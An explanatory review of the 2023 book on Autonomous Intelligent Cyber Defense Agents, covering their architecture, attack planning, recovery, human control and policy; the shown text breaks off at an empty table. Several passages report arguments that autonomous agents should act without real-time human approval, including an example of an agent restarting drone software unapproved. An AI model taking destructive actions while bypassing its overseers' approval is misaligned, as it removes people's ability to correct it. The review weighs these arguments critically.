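# Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA): A Comprehensive Guide, edited by Alexander Kott (2023)

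## The book, its premise and its origins

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA): A Comprehensive Guide* is a book of 21 chapters and about 445 pages, which Springer published in June 2023 as volume 87 of the series Advances in Information Security. An AICA is a program that resides on a computer system and defends it against intruders. If one gets in, the program responds to the attack and restores the system. It usually does all this without human direction.

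Alexander Kott edited the book and wrote its opening chapter. At the time, he was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, where he had earlier headed the Network Science Division. He had also managed research programs at DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency.

Sixty-one people wrote the chapters. Many work for military laboratories, including those of the US Army, Navy and Air Force and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Others come from Argonne and Pacific Northwest, two national laboratories of the US Department of Energy, or from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. A large group comes from universities such as Delft, Masaryk and Vanderbilt, and a smaller one from companies, including Northrop Grumman. Most of the book is about agents that have not yet been built, but the last three chapters describe prototypes.

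### The case for an agent that acts

Most security tools monitor network traffic and files, look for malicious patterns, and raise an alert when they find one. In his opening chapter, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (2023), Kott calls such tools "watchers" and wants AICA to be a "doer". He grants that today's tools take small actions, such as blocking a suspicious connection or quarantining a file. But they hardly ever weigh several options against a capable attacker, carry out a response of many steps, or restore the damaged system afterward, leaving that work to human analysts and administrators.

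Kott made the same complaint to AFCEA, a US association for people in military communications and electronics. He was talking partly about SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) tools, which already automate some reactions to an alert. He wanted them to be more intelligent, to deal with unpredictable combinations, and available locally on sub-networks.

This rests on the assumption that prevention will keep failing. Kott writes that even well-protected systems suffer successful attacks, and he sees no reason to expect this to change. The aim is therefore cyber resilience, which Ligo, Kott and Linkov define in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) as a system's ability to absorb, recover from and adapt to attacks.

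Kott gives three reasons why the software should act alone. First, skilled defenders are scarce, though he gives no figures, while the number of systems that need defending keeps growing. Robots and self-driving cars add to the problem because their designers intend them to run with little or no human involvement. Second, if a remote monitoring center protects a system, one of the first things that sophisticated malware (hostile software) may do is degrade the link to that center or send fake messages over it. Third, Kott thinks the defense may have to react within seconds or less, because an incident response team would have no time to act if a criminal took control of a car at high speed or a plane in the air.

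His main example is a single vehicle or industrial robot with one or more computers on board, connected to sensors and to the machinery they control. Malware has compromised at least one of the computers, or the owner suspects that it has. The malware has also disabled or faked the vehicle's communications with its remote operators, so the analysts at the center can't get trustworthy data from its sensors or send back a remedy. A passenger is unlikely to have the skill or time to fight the intruder, so the defense has to come from software already on the vehicle.

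Of the three reasons, scarcity and speed support automation, but much of that automation could run in a remote center. The broken link is the main reason to put the agent on the vehicle itself. Kott's case is therefore weaker for an office network with a dependable connection and a competent security team than for a drone out of radio contact.

Kott allows for this when he describes how the agent and a remote center would share the work. He writes in the introduction that human-based cyber-defense "must be replaced", but he goes on to defend a milder position. A competent center has more comprehensive capabilities than the agent, so the agent matters most when help cannot arrive in time. If malware proves too much for the agent, outside intervention becomes necessary. Kott asks for a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth, and another for coordinating the agent and the center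 when both are at work. He does not say what either protocol would contain. The handover protocol would be hard to write, since malware that can imitate the center's messages might also imitate a handover.

Kott uses "agent" to mean software that perceives its environment, then plans and carries out actions to reach its goals. It may be one program or a team of smaller ones. Because some of its actions are destructive, such as deleting software or cutting connections, it must follow rules of engagement, which are limits that people set in advance on what it may do. Kott also distinguishes AICA from the old and controversial idea of a "good virus", a benign program that spreads by itself. A person or an authorized process installs the agent, and it may copy itself to another computer only in exceptional, well-specified conditions, and only within a friendly network.

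### From a NATO research group to a book

The idea came out of NATO, whose Science and Technology Organization started a research group, IST-152, on "Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense and Resilience" in September 2016. Kott chaired it, as he mentions in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), and Paul Théron, then at the French company Thales, was its co-lead. The group set out to produce a technical roadmap and a reference architecture, a general design that different builders can share. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Théron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) argues for starting with the design because agents that NATO countries develop or buy separately are far more likely to work together if they follow a common one.

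In October 2017 the group held a workshop in Prague, which Kott chaired with Michal Pěchouček of the Czech Technical University. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) lists eight questions the participants thought particularly important. Most were engineering questions, such as what data the agent could observe and how it would plan a complex course of action (a sequence of steps to counter an attack or repair its effects). Others concerned how the agent would collaborate with humans and how anyone could be sure that it would not take undesirable destructive actions.

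Two of the participants, Ryan Thomas of the US Air Force and Martin Drašar of Masaryk University, were cautious about the setting on which Kott's case depends. They wrote that agents on vehicles and other mobile platforms would be short of power, space and processing capacity as well as connectivity. They also thought it debatable whether agents would be worth the extra training and certification for some systems in unreliable environments, including those that need accurate decisions under all conditions. Kott shows that a vehicle without a communications link needs a local defender, but not that a good enough one will fit on board.

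The group's first design went online in March 2018 as *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*. The paper by Théron and colleagues from the same year already has the five main functions that the book keeps: sensing, planning, collaboration, action and learning. Its agents patrol NATO networks in groups and hunt for enemy malware, a bolder design than the one in Kott's 2023 chapter, where the agent mostly stays where someone installed it. The paper is more modest about where agents would be used. Théron and colleagues expected security centers to go on monitoring office systems, and reserved the agents for weapons, communications, onboard automation and command systems in combat.

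In September 2019, the Army Research Laboratory published a longer version, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, by Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019). The group put this text in the online record that had held the first version, which is why the book dates Release 2.0 to 2018. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, agents with the capabilities they wanted were not yet available. The report covers work up to October 2019, while Kott writes in his chapter that the NATO project ended in 2020.

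By then Kott and Théron were presenting the idea to wider audiences. In November 2019 they presented *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* at a military communications conference, setting out the group's results and 12 technological challenges that researchers still had to meet. In 2020 they published "Doers, Not Watchers" in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and Kott's chapter cites that article for its central contrast. He also drew part of his account of the architecture from *Reference Architecture of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, a 2020 book chapter he wrote with Théron and others.

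The AICA International Working Group, which Théron founded and first chaired, continued the research after the NATO project. Nate Evans of Argonne National Laboratory was its president when the book came out, and the laboratory dates its own part in the international effort to 2017. A first international conference on the agents took place in Paris in March 2021. There Ligo and colleagues warned that most ways of assessing systems have limitations in measuring resilience, which the field promises to improve. During 2021 the working group also built a prototype, AICAproto21, which Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues describe in *Case Study A* (2023), one of the book's last chapters.

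### What the book added to the 2019 report

The 2019 report is 154 pages long and focuses on the design of the agent. It begins with an overview of the architecture, followed by a chapter on each of the five functions and appendices that cover most other subjects. The book covers the same functions at greater length and expands on subjects that the report treated briefly.

| Subject | 2019 NATO report | 2023 book |
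|---|---|---|
| Setting | A single military platform, such as a vehicle, vessel or drone | Military and civilian systems, including power grids, spacecraft and large computing arrays |
| Planning | One chapter on planning and choosing actions | Separate chapters on response and on recovery |
| Learning | A chapter on how the agent learns from its own experience | A chapter on learning about the attacker, with self-improvement under adaptivity |
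| Deception | An appendix | A chapter on camouflage |
| People | Provisions for remote control, and an appendix on security and trust | Chapters on human interaction and on command |
| Testing | No separate chapter | A chapter on testing and measurement |
| Risk and policy | Brief treatment of risk among the opening assumptions | A chapter on each |
| Examples | Appendices, including a simple "Hello, World" agent | Three case studies |

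The separate chapter on recovery fills a gap. Kott criticizes existing tools for leaving both response and recovery to people, yet the 2019 report has no chapter on recovery. The book's examples are also somewhat better. One appendix to the report follows imaginary agents through 28 seconds of activity, but by 2023 the working group had a prototype to describe.

Moving beyond the battlefield changes the argument more than Kott acknowledges. In the 2019 report, Kott and colleagues assume that a vehicle loses contact because an enemy is jamming its radio or because its own side is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. A family car doesn't routinely face either situation. In the 2023 book, the malware itself has to cut or fake the link, so the case for an onboard agent depends more on what attackers can do once they are inside.

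The treatment of risk changes in a similar way. Both texts acknowledge that the agent might break the computer it is protecting. The 2019 text weighs that danger against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing, while Kott's later chapter refers more generally to the losses that might follow from inaction. A power company or a car maker would probably find these risks harder to weigh than an army at war would, and it would also have to answer to customers, regulators and courts. The wider proposal therefore needs the new chapters on risk and policy.

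Of the report's eleven named authors, only Kott, Théron and Drašar wrote for the book. Most of its other contributors brought work from related fields, such as game theory, the psychology of human-machine teams and the engineering of computer-controlled physical systems.

### How the book is laid out

After Kott's introduction, chapters 2 to 5 cover the agent's architecture and how it perceives and makes sense of its surroundings. Chapters 6 to 8 cover how it learns about the adversary and makes plans. The book treats response (acting against an attack under way) separately from recovery (returning the system to working order). Chapters 9 to 11 cover how agents survive, through camouflage and adapting under attack, and how they cooperate, through negotiation.

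The second half is more about use. Chapter 12 covers the people who work with the agents, chapters 13 and 14 cover testing and deployment, and chapter 15 covers the commanders of operations that involve many agents. Chapters 16 and 17 are about risk and policy. In chapter 18, Shouhuai Xu, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, collects the unsolved problems and sorts them into engineering problems and research problems. The case studies then present AICAproto21, as well as agents for the "tactical edge" (front-line conditions with little computing power and poor connections) and monitoring programs called sentinels.

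Kott calls the reference architecture a step toward a solution and a common vocabulary, and he expects actual agents to differ dramatically. The book's contributors also differ on the role of humans. Théron assumes agents that work with no human in the loop, while in the chapter on human interactions, operators approve or modify the agent's actions when conditions permit. Kott doubts that intervention during an attack would help. The book ends with the third case study and has no closing chapter in which Kott settles such differences.

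## How the agent is meant to perceive, learn, plan and cooperate

The agent in the book has the five functions that Kott and colleagues set out in their 2019 report. They form a loop in which the agent notices that something is wrong, chooses a response, consults other agents if necessary, acts, and learns from the result. Kott describes what each function receives and produces.

| Function | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
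|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and world state identification | Data about the system and the agent itself, plus patterns from past experience | The agent works out the system's current state and looks for signs of trouble | A problem, such as a compromised computer |
| Planning and action selection | The problem, a stock of possible actions, and the agent's goals and limits | A planner proposes one or more responses, and a selector chooses among them | A plan that is ready to run |
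| Collaboration and negotiation | The agent's own conclusions, and data from other agents or a command center | The agents exchange conclusions and settle their differences | A joint conclusion or plan |
| Action execution | The plan | The agent takes each step, then checks that it ran and had the right effect | Changes to the system and, if necessary, to the plan |
| Learning and knowledge improvement | Feedback from the other functions and from the agent's actions | The agent compares its results with its goals | Updated knowledge |

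The selector also removes steps from the plan that don't suit the situation and adds any preparation, precautions or follow-up needed. When there is no time for this, Kott would let the agent fall back on simple rules that link a condition to an action. Execution is the only one of the five functions without its own chapter, although good plans can easily fail during execution.

### Perception

*Perception of the Environment* (Drašar, 2023) describes sensing as a pipeline. Physical sensors measure quantities such as temperature, while "logical" sensors are sources of data within software, such as a list of running programs or a probe on the network. Other programs, which Drašar calls transformers, then condense the data. For example, they might turn a record of individual network packets into a summary of which computers are communicating, and then into a warning that one connection is unusual.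 The agent bases its decisions on the resulting picture of the world.

That picture will always be incomplete. Sensors report at different intervals, so some evidence of an event may arrive in one time slice and the rest in the next. An agent that waits longer before each decision will know more but may react too late. Extra sensors help, but they use more power and bandwidth.

An intruder may also falsify the data. Drašar gives the example of malware that takes over system calls, the requests through which programs get information from the operating system. Extra sensors on the same machine would be useless because they rely on the same calls. Among other remedies, he suggests that several agents share what they perceive. But sharing requires a working connection, which Kott's vehicle may not have.

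### Théron's micro-agents and decision model

In *Alternative Architectural Approaches*, Théron (2023) proposes building each AICA from many micro-agents, a design he calls MASCARA (Multi Agent System Centric AICA Reference Architecture). Each micro-agent is a small container for a method, an algorithm or some data. It takes an input, processes it and returns an output. Some micro-agents make decisions, while others store knowledge, learn, communicate with the outside world or enforce limits on what the AICA may do. An orchestrator manages the messages between them.

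This makes the agent flexible. Builders could run copies of an important micro-agent in case malware destroys one. On a device with little memory, they could leave out learning and load the necessary knowledge in advance. However, Théron's agent relies more on its surroundings than Kott's does. It sends orders to outside tools, such as a honeypot (a decoy computer for diverting attackers), while Kott's agent carries out the steps itself.

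Researchers often recommend machine learning for the agent's decisions, including reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes. Théron objects that this reduces decision-making to a "well-rehearsed, goal-focused process". A program trained on one kind of data will give one kind of answer, but an attacker makes many moves and adapts to the defense. Blocking the first move may be a mistake if the malware responds with something worse.

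Théron's alternative, Deep Decision-Making, draws on research into how people decide under pressure, including his own doctoral thesis about a firefighter's experience of a critical incident. The agent would gather information, seeking more if any was missing. It would then interpret the situation, anticipate the consequences, and develop and evaluate options before choosing one. Each step could combine machine learning with other techniques. A supervising component would monitor the process and redirect it when, for instance, the agent had too little information. Théron compares this to metacognition, a person's awareness and control of their own thinking.

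His objection is stronger against a program that classifies attacks than against one trained by reinforcement learning, which can learn to maximize its reward over a long series of moves, including against an opponent. He also says little about how the supervisor would know when to intervene. The working group's 2021 prototype used only fixed rules, so it did not test the idea.

### Learning about the attacker

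In *Learning About the Adversary*, Nadeem, Verwer and Yang (2023) raise a more practical objection to supervised learning, a common kind of machine learning. It needs examples already labeled, for instance as "attack" or "harmless", and good examples are hard to get. Companies often cannot share records of real attacks because the data may contain sensitive client information. Public collections soon go out of date, and some are misleadingly easy. Researchers made CTU-13, a well-known collection of network traffic, by running infected virtual machines. A program can pick out nearly all the malicious traffic in it from the source address and port number alone, which would almost never work on a real network. Labels may also be wrong, especially those that assign malware to a family. Attackers keep changing their methods, so even accurate labels lose their value.

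The three authors therefore prefer tools that need few labels or none. The one they describe in most detail is SAGE, which they had presented in *SAGE* (2021). It takes the alerts from an intrusion detection system and produces attack graphs, which are diagrams of the steps leading to an attacker's objective. Older methods build such graphs from expert knowledge and scans for known weaknesses, so they show routes that an attacker could take. SAGE shows routes that attackers did take, provided that their actions set off alerts. It works in five steps:

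1. It labels each alert with the attacker's probable purpose, such as scanning the network or stealing data, and groups the alerts into "episodes" that each represent one action.
2. It puts the episodes in order for each pair of attacker and victim, and divides them into separate attempts.
3. From these sequences it learns a probabilistic automaton, a map of states with the probability of moving from one to another.
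4. It runs the sequences through the automaton again to find the state to which each episode belongs.
5. It draws a graph for each objective that attackers reached on each victim's computer.

The automaton models each attempt backward from its end. Serious alerts, such as those for stolen data, tend to come last, and they are so rare that a method that looks for frequent events would discard them as noise. The automaton's states also help SAGE distinguish similar alerts that led to different outcomes.

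Nadeem and colleagues ran SAGE on data from two college security competitions. In one, six attacking teams set off 330,270 alerts, which SAGE reduced to 93 graphs. In the other, it reduced more than a million alerts to 139 graphs. Attackers who returned to an objective took a shorter path in 84.5% of cases, presumably because they already knew the way in. Two victims had identical graphs, down to the timing, which suggested that the attackers had used a script.

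These findings are plausible, but that is weak evidence because Nadeem and colleagues chose the model's settings by trial and error until the picture matched their intuition about the data. *Robust Attack Graph Generation* (2022) identifies two other weaknesses. A series of alerts must follow a path in the automaton exactly, and SAGE can still miss the rare alerts it is supposed to bring out. The paper proposes scoring how closely a series matches a path instead of requiring an exact match.

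The chapter also covers ASSERT, which sorts a continuous stream of alerts into models of attack behavior without needing labels. Over a month at a real security center, it kept about 20 to 25 models while processing tens of millions of alerts. Another tool, HeAT, starts from one critical alert and works back through earlier episodes, scoring how much each contributed. It learned to score from a small set of examples that analysts labeled. In two attacks that used the same exploit, it discarded 71% and 92% of the episodes as irrelevant.

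Nadeem and colleagues admit that none of the three tools is fully autonomous. They summarize attacks for human analysts, while an AICA would have to use the information itself, preferably before the attack ends. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024) comes closer by using SAGE's graphs to predict what an attacker will do next.

### Planning a response

The obvious response to an attack can do more harm than the attack. Musman and Booker (2023), in *Response Planning*, give the example of an email worm. Shutting down the mail server could stop the worm, but it would also stop any work that relied on email. A planner therefore has to weigh the harm a response would do against the harm of waiting, usually without knowing exactly what the attacker has done. Musman and Booker doubt that reinforcement learning is ready for this, since it needs large amounts of training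 data. Simulations could supply the data, but the results might not carry over to real systems.

They instead treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner can't observe the network's true state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and sensor report. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker controls a certain computer, and that its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the computer is compromised. If the sensor raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 32%. The alarm is still more likely to be false than true, but ignoring it may be too risky.

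Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, show how a planner might weigh that risk in a network of four computers. Two are targets, and the attacker has to go through one of the other two to reach them. The defender earns 10 points for each turn in which both targets are safe, and loses 800 if the attacker takes either one. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one of the computers in between, or 50 for resetting everything. A 30-point reset is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing a target by about four percentage points, even before counting future earnings. For some versions of this small problem, the best strategy had more than 100,000 decision points.

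A planner could not work out every possibility for a real network in time, so Musman and Booker's prototype, ARCR (Automated Reasoning about Cyber Response), samples them. It uses a simulator in which an attacker and a defender move against each other. From states the network might be in, ARCR simulates a limited number of possible futures and estimates which action will give the best total score. It takes that action, waits for the next sensor reports and plans again.

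The simulator records only an attack's effects on each computer, file or other asset, such as whether the attacker has altered the asset, made it unavailable or used it without permission, and whether the damage would survive a restart. It leaves out the details of individual attacks, since one public catalog alone lists more than 170,000 vulnerabilities.

Musman and Booker tested ARCR on a simulated business network. One server held sales and inventory files, which a program combined into a status report on another server. The simulated attacker already controlled one computer and stole login details from it. It always took the most rewarding path to a target.

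When the attacker had stolen one account, ARCR's sensors missed the theft but detected the move to the sales server. ARCR could restore the server, but the attacker could then return using the same account. When ARCR could also disable the account, it chose to do so unless this would disrupt the business too much. When the attacker also had an administrator's account for the other server, ARCR chose to disable one of the accounts at the outset, because waiting would force it to take a much more disruptive action later.

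ARCR had difficulty when three accounts were stolen, because it could disable only one per turn and the attacker needed just two moves to compromise a target. Musman and Booker solved this by giving it a single action that disabled all the stolen accounts. ARCR can choose only from the actions that people have included in its model, however far it looks ahead.

In simple cases, ARCR took less than 10 seconds on an ordinary laptop to choose a response for a system with 1,024 assets, and less than 2 seconds for one with 512. This is close to the speed Kott wants, though a small computer on a drone would probably take longer.

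The tests are good evidence that ARCR can find sensible responses, including preventive ones, when its model is right, but much weaker evidence that it would defeat a real attacker. Musman and Booker give no success rate and do not compare ARCR with another planner. Their method also needs an assumption about the attacker's strategy, and the attacker in these tests was simple. They suggest adding new techniques to the model as defenders observe them. A tool like SAGE could help with this, but they do not describe a working link between SAGE and ARCR.

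### Planning a recovery

A system may still be in poor condition after the attacker is stopped. *Recovery Planning* (Ma, Neema and Sztipanovits, 2023) covers this later stage, using a city as its main example. In one attack, the attacker cuts off the controller of a traffic light at a key intersection, so the light stays red in one direction and a long queue forms. The city could switch the light to blinking yellow, which is quick but not ideal, or divert traffic during repairs. Other city services may be closing lanes or redirecting vehicles for their own reasons, so a sensible repair could conflict with their work.

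The planner first has to reduce the number of options. If it can accept or reject each of 20 actions, there are already more than a million combinations. Ma and colleagues use integer linear programming, a method for finding the best set of choices under fixed constraints. Each action i has a priority wᵢ and a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the planner accepts the action and 0 if it does not. The planner maximizes the sum of wᵢxᵢ under three conditions:

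- If actions i and j conflict, xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1, so it can accept only one of them.
- If they depend on each other, xᵢ = xⱼ, so it must accept both or neither.
- From any set of alternatives, it can accept at most one.

These constraints can rule out two actions that conflict, but not three that are harmful only in combination. The next stage might detect such a problem, because it uses a simulator to reproduce the city after the attack and predict what would happen under each remaining plan. The researchers can vary the number of vehicles and their starting times, so the prediction for each moment is a range of outcomes.

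The planner then checks these predictions against the city's requirements, which Ma and colleagues write in a formal language called Signal Temporal Logic with Uncertainty. One requirement is that, with 95% confidence, the air quality index should never exceed 100 in the next 10 hours. A plan satisfies this "strongly" if the entire 95% confidence interval stays at or below 100 throughout that time, and "weakly" if at least part of the interval is at or below 100 at all times.

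This is a more exact test than asking an operator whether a plan looks reasonable, but it applies only to the simulated city. If the simulator models drivers' behavior inaccurately, a plan can pass the test and still fail on the road. The confidence interval also narrows with more samples, so it mostly shows how precisely the planner has estimated the average outcome, and an unusually bad day could fall well outside it.

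The setting is also very different from that of Kott's isolated vehicle, because Ma and colleagues put their planner in a city operations center and run the simulations in the cloud. They say the approach would suit other systems that combine computers with physical equipment, but an agent without a connection would have to do all the planning and simulation on board.

### Cooperation, camouflage and adaptation

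Separate agents can also make conflicting plans. For example, one might cut a connection that another needs to restore its software. In Kott's design, an agent that can't reach a satisfactory conclusion alone asks others for theirs, and they negotiate until their conclusions are consistent. In *Collaboration and Negotiation*, Chatterjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023) examine algorithms for reaching such an agreement when information is uncertain and there may be no central agent to decide. They also discuss how agents can communicate securely, including how to verify that the agents behave safely and how to avoid detection. Their example is a simulation in which several agents navigate and communicate.

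A group of cooperating agents can see more than one agent can, but it also gives an attacker more ways in. Kott warns that messages could reveal an agent to the malware, so it may sometimes have to work alone. Théron adds that an agent needs a way to tell whether an unfamiliar agent is a friend or an intruder. Musman and Booker note that an agent that can delete users and files is an attractive target, and they consider a cooperating group especially difficult to secure.

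In *Strategic Cyber Camouflage*, Kiekintveld, Laszka and colleagues (2023) study how to make agents harder to find with decoys and disguised network features, and use game theory to decide how to deploy them. In *Adaptivity and Antifragility*, Uzunov, Vo and colleagues (2023) want agents to be "antifragile", meaning they would come out of an attack stronger than before.

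## Human control, trust, ethics and law

An agent that can delete software and cut connections can also do damage. Kott calls it a robot that "by necessity, must be given a chain saw". In *Risk Management*, Ligo, Kott and colleagues (2023) describe four kinds of harm:

- Functional: the agent stops the system from doing its job, for instance by shutting down a service when it did not need to.
- Safety: the agent injures or kills people. In their example, it defends an oil refinery but accidentally disables critical controls, and the explosion kills people living nearby.
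- Security: the agent creates a new weakness that lets intruders in or data out.
- Ethical: the agent unfairly puts some people ahead of others, as a self-driving car might if it protected its passengers by endangering pedestrians.

The cause could be a wrong prediction, faulty data or an attack on the agent itself. Agents that work in groups might also lose messages, receive forged ones, or behave together in ways that nobody could predict from watching a single agent.

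Kott says users will accept the agent if they decide that its advantages outweigh its risks. This reasoning applies to the refinery's owner but not to its neighbors, who may gain nothing from the agent and have no say in whether to install it.

### Should people intervene during an attack?

Ligo and colleagues argue that having a person approve or stop the agent's actions in real time, an obvious safeguard, could make matters worse. Software can block a data breach in a fraction of a second, but not if an operator has to review the alert first. Even a well-trained operator may be too slow when an attack hits many points at once. Someone who takes over halfway through a response may also misunderstand the situation and ruin a plan that was working.

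They compare this to a self-driving car that starts to swerve when a child runs into the road. A driver who grabs the wheel may react too late or spoil the maneuver. Kott uses a similar example and adds that the driver is probably out of practice. He thinks a person's chances are even worse in cyber-defense, because cars are at least designed for human drivers, while attacks involve too much information and events too brief for the human mind to handle.

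The comparison with self-driving cars has limits. Engineers can test a car's reactions on the road and compare its accident record with that of human drivers, but AICA has no such record. People may also have more time to think about an intrusion, which can last weeks, than about a road emergency, which is over in seconds.

Ligo and colleagues say that the driver should keep out of the way only if the car's chance of error is "sufficiently low". How low depends on the harm a mistake would do. If an agent takes a wrong action with probability p, and a wrong action causes a loss of L, the expected loss is pL when the agent acts alone. An operator who must approve each action catches a share c of the wrong ones, but approval adds a loss of D per incident through delay and the operator's own mistakes. The expected loss with approval is therefore (1 − c)pL + D, so approval is worthwhile when cpL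 is greater than D.

The figures below are illustrative and based on the assumptions that the operator catches half of the wrong actions and that approval deducts 20 points per incident.

| Agent's error rate | Cost of a wrong action | Expected loss, agent alone | Expected loss with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 25 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 520 |

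If the penalty for a mistake is 1,000 points, the agent should act alone when it is wrong less than 4% of the time. The threshold falls to 0.04%, or one mistake in 2,500 actions, if the penalty is 100,000 points, as it might be for a refinery explosion. It would rise if a delay could let the attacker cause the explosion.

Nobody can yet quantify this comparison. Ligo and colleagues write that human-labeled data on the agents' actions, risks and harmful effects is "probably non-existent". They also concede that it is not entirely clear when people should override the agent. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to require approval for everything, but it gives only weak support for never requiring it.

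### Control before and after an attack

Kott wants people to control the agent mainly by choosing its goals and training data and testing its behavior before deployment, then monitoring its performance and adjusting its goals and constraints while it runs. Ligo and colleagues discuss five ways of shaping its behavior and admit that each has limits.

The most familiar method is to choose the examples the agent learns from. But good, up-to-date examples are scarce, as Nadeem and colleagues describe, and an agent trained on biased examples may produce biased results. Past data also can't prepare it for a new kind of attack.

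Designers can also account for risk in the rewards for reinforcement learning. An agent defending several military targets might earn the most points for keeping them all intact, earn a few for saving resources, and lose points for endangering friendly systems. This works only if the designers can measure the danger. They would also have to decide how many points the safety of people living near a refinery is worth, which is an ethical choice.

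Another option is a second agent that monitors the first agent's plans, estimates their risk, and changes the first agent's behavior or repairs the damage. Ligo and colleagues also sketch a version based on generative adversarial networks, in which two programs train against each other. People would collect examples of acceptable actions. The AICA would imitate these examples, and the other program would try to tell the imitations from the originals until it no longer could. Both versions need data that is very scarce, and a monitoring agent would give intruders one more program to attack.

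The AICA could simulate an action before taking it. To show why this is difficult, Ligo and colleagues use the example of AFSIM, a combat simulator that can treat an aircraft as a moving point or model its flight in detail. The detailed version takes too much computing for immediate decisions, so an agent that must act quickly would have to use a cruder one. A wrong prediction could then create false confidence in a harmful action.

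Finally, people can write fixed rules for an agent, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Suppose an agent has learned to shut down an oil pipeline whenever someone gains unauthorized access. A rule could cancel or reverse the shutdown if a community needed the oil for heating on a cold day. Nobody can write a rule for every situation, so Ligo and colleagues suggest general principles, though these can't prevent unforeseen outcomes.

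Fixed rules look the most practical of these methods for now, because designers can write them without a large record of past harm. Such rules can also forbid irreversible actions. But the pipeline rule would work only if the agent had information about the weather and who depended on the oil.

### What operators know that the agent does not

In *Human Interactions*, Holder, Chen and colleagues (2023) start with the people who use the defended machine, such as soldiers or industrial workers. Few of them are security experts, and the agent may disable equipment they need. For example, a drone's agent might be about to restart the camera software while the drone is watching over troops in danger. The troops might sensibly accept some cyber risk until the danger has passed, and they may have information about the mission that the agent lacks.

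The book's best answer to the case against human intervention is that the right response to an attack also depends on what people need the machine for at that moment, even if the agent understands the attack better than any person could.

Holder and colleagues want the agent to share three levels of information: what it is doing and planning, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. They propose adding a log to the AICA Reference Architecture to record this. The log would follow the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making that people and software could both use.

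An imaginary mission with two drones illustrates how the log works. The agent on one drone notices unusual processor activity, and then the drone's camera stops responding. The agent restarts the surveillance software, which takes 10 minutes. The other drone's agent sees the gap in coverage, compares the importance of the two drones' targets and asks to take over the first drone's target. A human commander reviews the second agent's reasoning and approves the request.

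The commander approves the change of target, but the agent carries out the restart without approval. This keeps the mission under human control and lets the agent complete the repair without interruption. Operators could also decide in advance that every change of target needs approval. The arrangement is a sensible compromise, although the restart still stops surveillance for 10 minutes without anyone's consent, and approval requires a working link to the commander. The example is a mock-up of an interface, so it does not show whether real operators would make better decisions with it.

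### How people would come to trust the agent

Kott expects users' trust in the agent to grow slowly. They would watch it handle many incidents and try to work out what it did and why, until they had enough evidence that it did the right things for the right reasons. Designers could help by having the agent explain its decisions and the information it used to make them.

Holder and colleagues want people's trust in the agent to match its abilities, since too much trust can be as harmful as too little. In some experiments they review, explanations helped people judge when to rely on a machine, but there is also evidence that a lot of explanation can lead to over-trust. Information about uncertainty added to people's workload in some studies but not in others. In an experiment by Ingram and colleagues, people who were generally inclined to trust machines were more likely than others to trust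 a program that classified images, particularly when it was wrong.

A further problem is that a learning agent's behavior may change after users have become used to it. Holder and colleagues ask how developers would revalidate the agent after such changes. They also want users to see malfunctions and odd behavior during training, before depending on the agent in operation.

Some machine-learning models are so opaque that even experts can't easily tell why they produced a result. Ligo and colleagues refer readers to an earlier discussion of these "black box" models by Fitzpatrick, but the book has no chapter or contributor of that name.

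Kott's account also leaves open how trust would begin. Users need to see the agent handle incidents before they trust it, but someone must first trust it enough to install it. An owner could start by requiring approval for risky actions and relax the requirement as the agent's record improved. That would also produce some of the missing data on how often the agent makes mistakes.

### Commanding many agents

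In *Command in AICA-Intensive Operations*, Norlander (2023), a former Swedish Air Force staff officer, separates command from control in military operations that involve many agents, and argues that only humans command. Following the researchers Pigeau and McCann, he defines command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". Control means managing risk through existing structures and processes, which both people and agents can do.

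A commander can't direct software from one millisecond to the next. Norlander proposes that commanders communicate their objectives, limits and acceptable trade-offs in advance, so that an agent makes the decision they would have made if present. Commanders would also shift decisions between people and agents as circumstances changed. Norlander treats the people and software as a "joint cognitive system" and judges it by whether the whole system reaches its goals.

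This fits well with the case for controlling the agent before and after an attack. But a human subordinate told to "protect the refinery" will understand much that the order leaves unstated, and Norlander gives little guidance on how to turn a commander's intentions into something a program can apply. He writes that his framework has proved highly effective for analyzing cyber operations, but the study he cites used two well-known cyberattacks, Stuxnet and NotPetya, to examine command, so it could not show how well people would command AICAs.

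Norlander also thinks that no military system should be truly autonomous, because even a system that acts alone should stay within its assigned task. In *AICA Development Challenges*, Xu (2023) raises the more technical concern that the AI of the time might not be able to support full autonomy. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but a more capable agent would still need to know which risks its commander was willing to take. Xu lists social, ethical and legal questions as a separate research area, alongside the agent's models and architecture.

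### Acting on other people's networks

Kott would allow destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides. In *Policy Issues*, Visner (2023), a former head of the signals intelligence program at the US National Security Agency, goes much further, suggesting that agents could detect hostile activity on an adversary's network and possibly block it before it leaves. He connects this to "defend forward", a US military doctrine of disrupting attackers' operations before they strike.

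Visner also describes two less aggressive approaches, which differ from "defend forward" mainly in whose permission the defender has.

| Approach | Where the defender acts | Who has agreed |
|---|---|---|
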